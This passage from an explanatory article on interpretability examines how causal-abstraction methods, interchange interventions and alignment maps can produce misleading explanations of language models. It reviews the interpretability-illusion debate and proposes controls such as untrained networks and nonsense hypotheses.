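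A rotation does not reliably prevent the problem. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best gender swap multiplied the odds by about 17 with the flexible map and 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were similar, at 12 and 13. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasite features in that model.

Testing on new vocabulary does not reveal them either. In another task, they trained a map to make the topic of a review determine its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Swapping from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert should make "negative" more likely, although both sentences are favourable. Even though the test used nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37.

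### Subspace illusions

The idea has a predecessor in Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They describe a network with one input x and three hidden neurons,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, with output 2h₂ + h₃.

The signal passes through h₃. The neuron h₁ is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and h₂ is dormant because it could affect the output but is the same for every input. Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. This happens because the swap uses the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to change h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

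They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The target variable was whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream.

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers into the running total. At least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions therefore cannot affect anything later. These dimensions form the null space, and the rest form the row space. The table shows how far swaps reduced the correct name's lead over the other name, and how often they changed the model's choice. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name took the lead on average.

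| Swapped | Reduction in lead | Choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The entire running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the running total, "null space" means the part that the three heads that copy the name cannot read. The direction in the running total keeps most of its effect in every version of the test. Most of the effect of the direction in the MLP comes from a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole MLP has a slight effect opposite to the expected one. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

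Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the running total, because every signal at that token has to pass through them. This helps against the kind of illusion they describe but not against parasite features. The carry and gender directions came from the running total. A parasite feature needs no disconnected part, since the network may use the discriminative direction for some other purpose and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs.

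### Is the null space a problem?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often overlap with the null space, and removing the overlap can make a good explanation look bad. In their example, the small network above, swapping along h₃, which everyone agrees is faithful, changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along only the row-space part of h₃ changes it to 1.8, 20 per cent of the full effect.

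The number depends on how one does the swap. Wu and colleagues use the row-space part at its reduced length, but a swap along a direction normally requires a direction of length 1. The table gives the share of the full effect that remains under each convention.

| Direction | Row-space part as it is | Row-space part rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ (faithful) | 20% | 100% |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ (illusory) | 40% | 100% |

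Without rescaling, the test rates the faithful direction as worse than the illusory one. With rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues use, the test doesn't distinguish between them, because a network with a single output has a one-dimensional row space and so every direction has the same row-space part. The example confirms that the test can fail, but it gives neither side much evidence about an MLP whose row space has 768 dimensions.

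Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. Swaps in the MLP changed the model's choice at most 4.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-2 solves 91.6 per cent of these sentences. They count this as a failure to find any structure, and report IIAs of around 85 per cent in their own work on Alpaca, another language model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the name's lead, so a swap in one component that removes nearly half of the lead matters even if it rarely reverses the choice.

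Their second experiment is also less open to this objection. In GPT-2 XL, swaps along a trained direction made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and similar swaps worked for other facts. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part, and swapping the entire MLP had almost no effect. Low accuracy cannot account for this pattern or for the carry result.

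The MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, and a swap along one direction might separate them. Makelov and colleagues concede that their experiments can't exclude this, but they consider it unlikely because the same reasoning would imply a cancelling pair in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components, including one with random weights.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

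More flexible maps cause a more general problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as one tests only values that some input can produce. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
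- In every layer, each possible answer results from some set of activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can look up the algorithm's output after any swap and return activations that make the network produce that output. The algorithm's structure comes from the map, and the network only distinguishes inputs and produces outputs.

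The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. The researchers used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on Pythia models with the IOI task. The maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent even on untrained models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only once training was complete.

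In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, the choice of map also changed the apparent location of a variable. IIA dropped in the third layer with linear maps, which suggested that the variable was easier to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, IIA was almost perfect in all three layers.

Unlike parasite features, these maps generalise poorly. IIA was low when the test sentences contained none of the names used in training, because a map that has to memorise its inputs can't handle new ones. The map for sentiment, by contrast, only had to connect two directions that already responded correctly to unfamiliar words.

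### Several explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025), which both papers led by Sutter cite, found that many different algorithms can align with the same network. Even a network with a faithful alignment can therefore fit more than one explanation, which in statistical terms makes the explanation non-identifiable.

Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three neurons and adds them in one step. To swap S = a + b, we change the first two neurons by equal amounts until their sum matches the source's. For the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), this turns the neurons into 3.5, 5.5 and 5, and the output is 14, as expected if the network used S. To swap T = b + c, we change the last two neurons in the same way and get 1, 4.5 and 6.5, which add up to 12, as expected if it used T. Both swaps use a rotation, and both hypotheses have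 an IIA of 100 per cent over all pairs, even though the network does not add any two of the numbers first.

The two hypotheses arguably do not conflict, because numbers can be added in any order and each hypothesis correctly predicts what its own swaps do. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the network with three hidden neurons, which one can view as copying its input in two different ways. But someone who reads S as a step that the network takes would be mistaken, and could not tell this from the score.

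### What causal abstraction can claim

The best defence of causal abstraction is that its proponents never claimed more than this. Wu and colleagues say that a simplified model with an IIA of 100 per cent is faithful under the interventions the researcher performed. On this reading, the carry result is a true discovery about Llama, since changing its activations in a certain way does change the tens digit, and anyone who wants to control the model can use that fact. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, there is also no independent record of the network's "real" algorithm that could prove the description wrong.

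The defence holds if the goal is to control Llama's output, but not if the goal is to explain it. A carry variable is supposed to explain how Llama gets 91 without intervention, and the plane appears to play almost no part in that. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be faithful.

That conclusion is right about the swaps researchers usually perform, but it less clearly applies to causal abstraction as a whole. Swapping V and U together in the invented network is also an intervention, and it exposes the parasite feature. Swapping all the MLP's neurons did the same for the direction in GPT-2 small. Both tests include activations that the hypothesis leaves out, as a reliable test must. A real variable might fail such a test if an opposing signal in the same component cancels it, so a failure is a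 reason to examine the component more closely.

### Checking a trained map

The simplest precaution is to restrict the map. A rotation can't memorise inputs as a reversible neural network can, and it failed to produce a carry variable where the flexible map succeeded. But a rotation also misses variables that the network represents non-linearly, and evidence for such variables is growing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Reporting the IIA for several kinds of map at least shows how much the agreement depends on the choice of map.

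Running the same search on an untrained network shows whether the map can do the task alone. If it scores nearly as well there, the result from the trained network is not evidence that the network uses the carry variable. A low score does not rule out a parasite feature, because such a feature needs a direction that steers the output, and a network may acquire one only through training.

A nonsense hypothesis is a better control for that case, because it is tested on the trained network with all its steering directions. The researcher keeps the location, the kind of map and the amount of training data the same, but replaces the proposed variable with one that the network can't plausibly have, such as a carry that changes the sum by 3. The proposed variable is supported only to the extent that it scores higher than the nonsense one. For the carry, that difference could be at most 3.4 percentage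 points, since every nonsense version scored at least 96.6 per cent.

A tester can then plot the outputs over the learned coordinates, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did, to see whether ordinary inputs lie in the regions that produce their own answers. This is practical for one or two coordinates. With more, a tester can swap all of them together and check whether the predicted change still occurs.

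Removing the coordinates tests whether the network needs them. The drop in accuracy should be compared with the drop after random removals and with the drop expected from losing the variable. A small drop is not conclusive, because language models can compensate for missing components, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out. Suppose two neurons both hold the carry, and later layers use the second only if the first is inactive. Removing the first would not reduce accuracy, although the network relies on it for every addition. For Llama, the case against the carry variable therefore rests on the map of outputs and the nonsense versions as well as on the 98.8 per cent.
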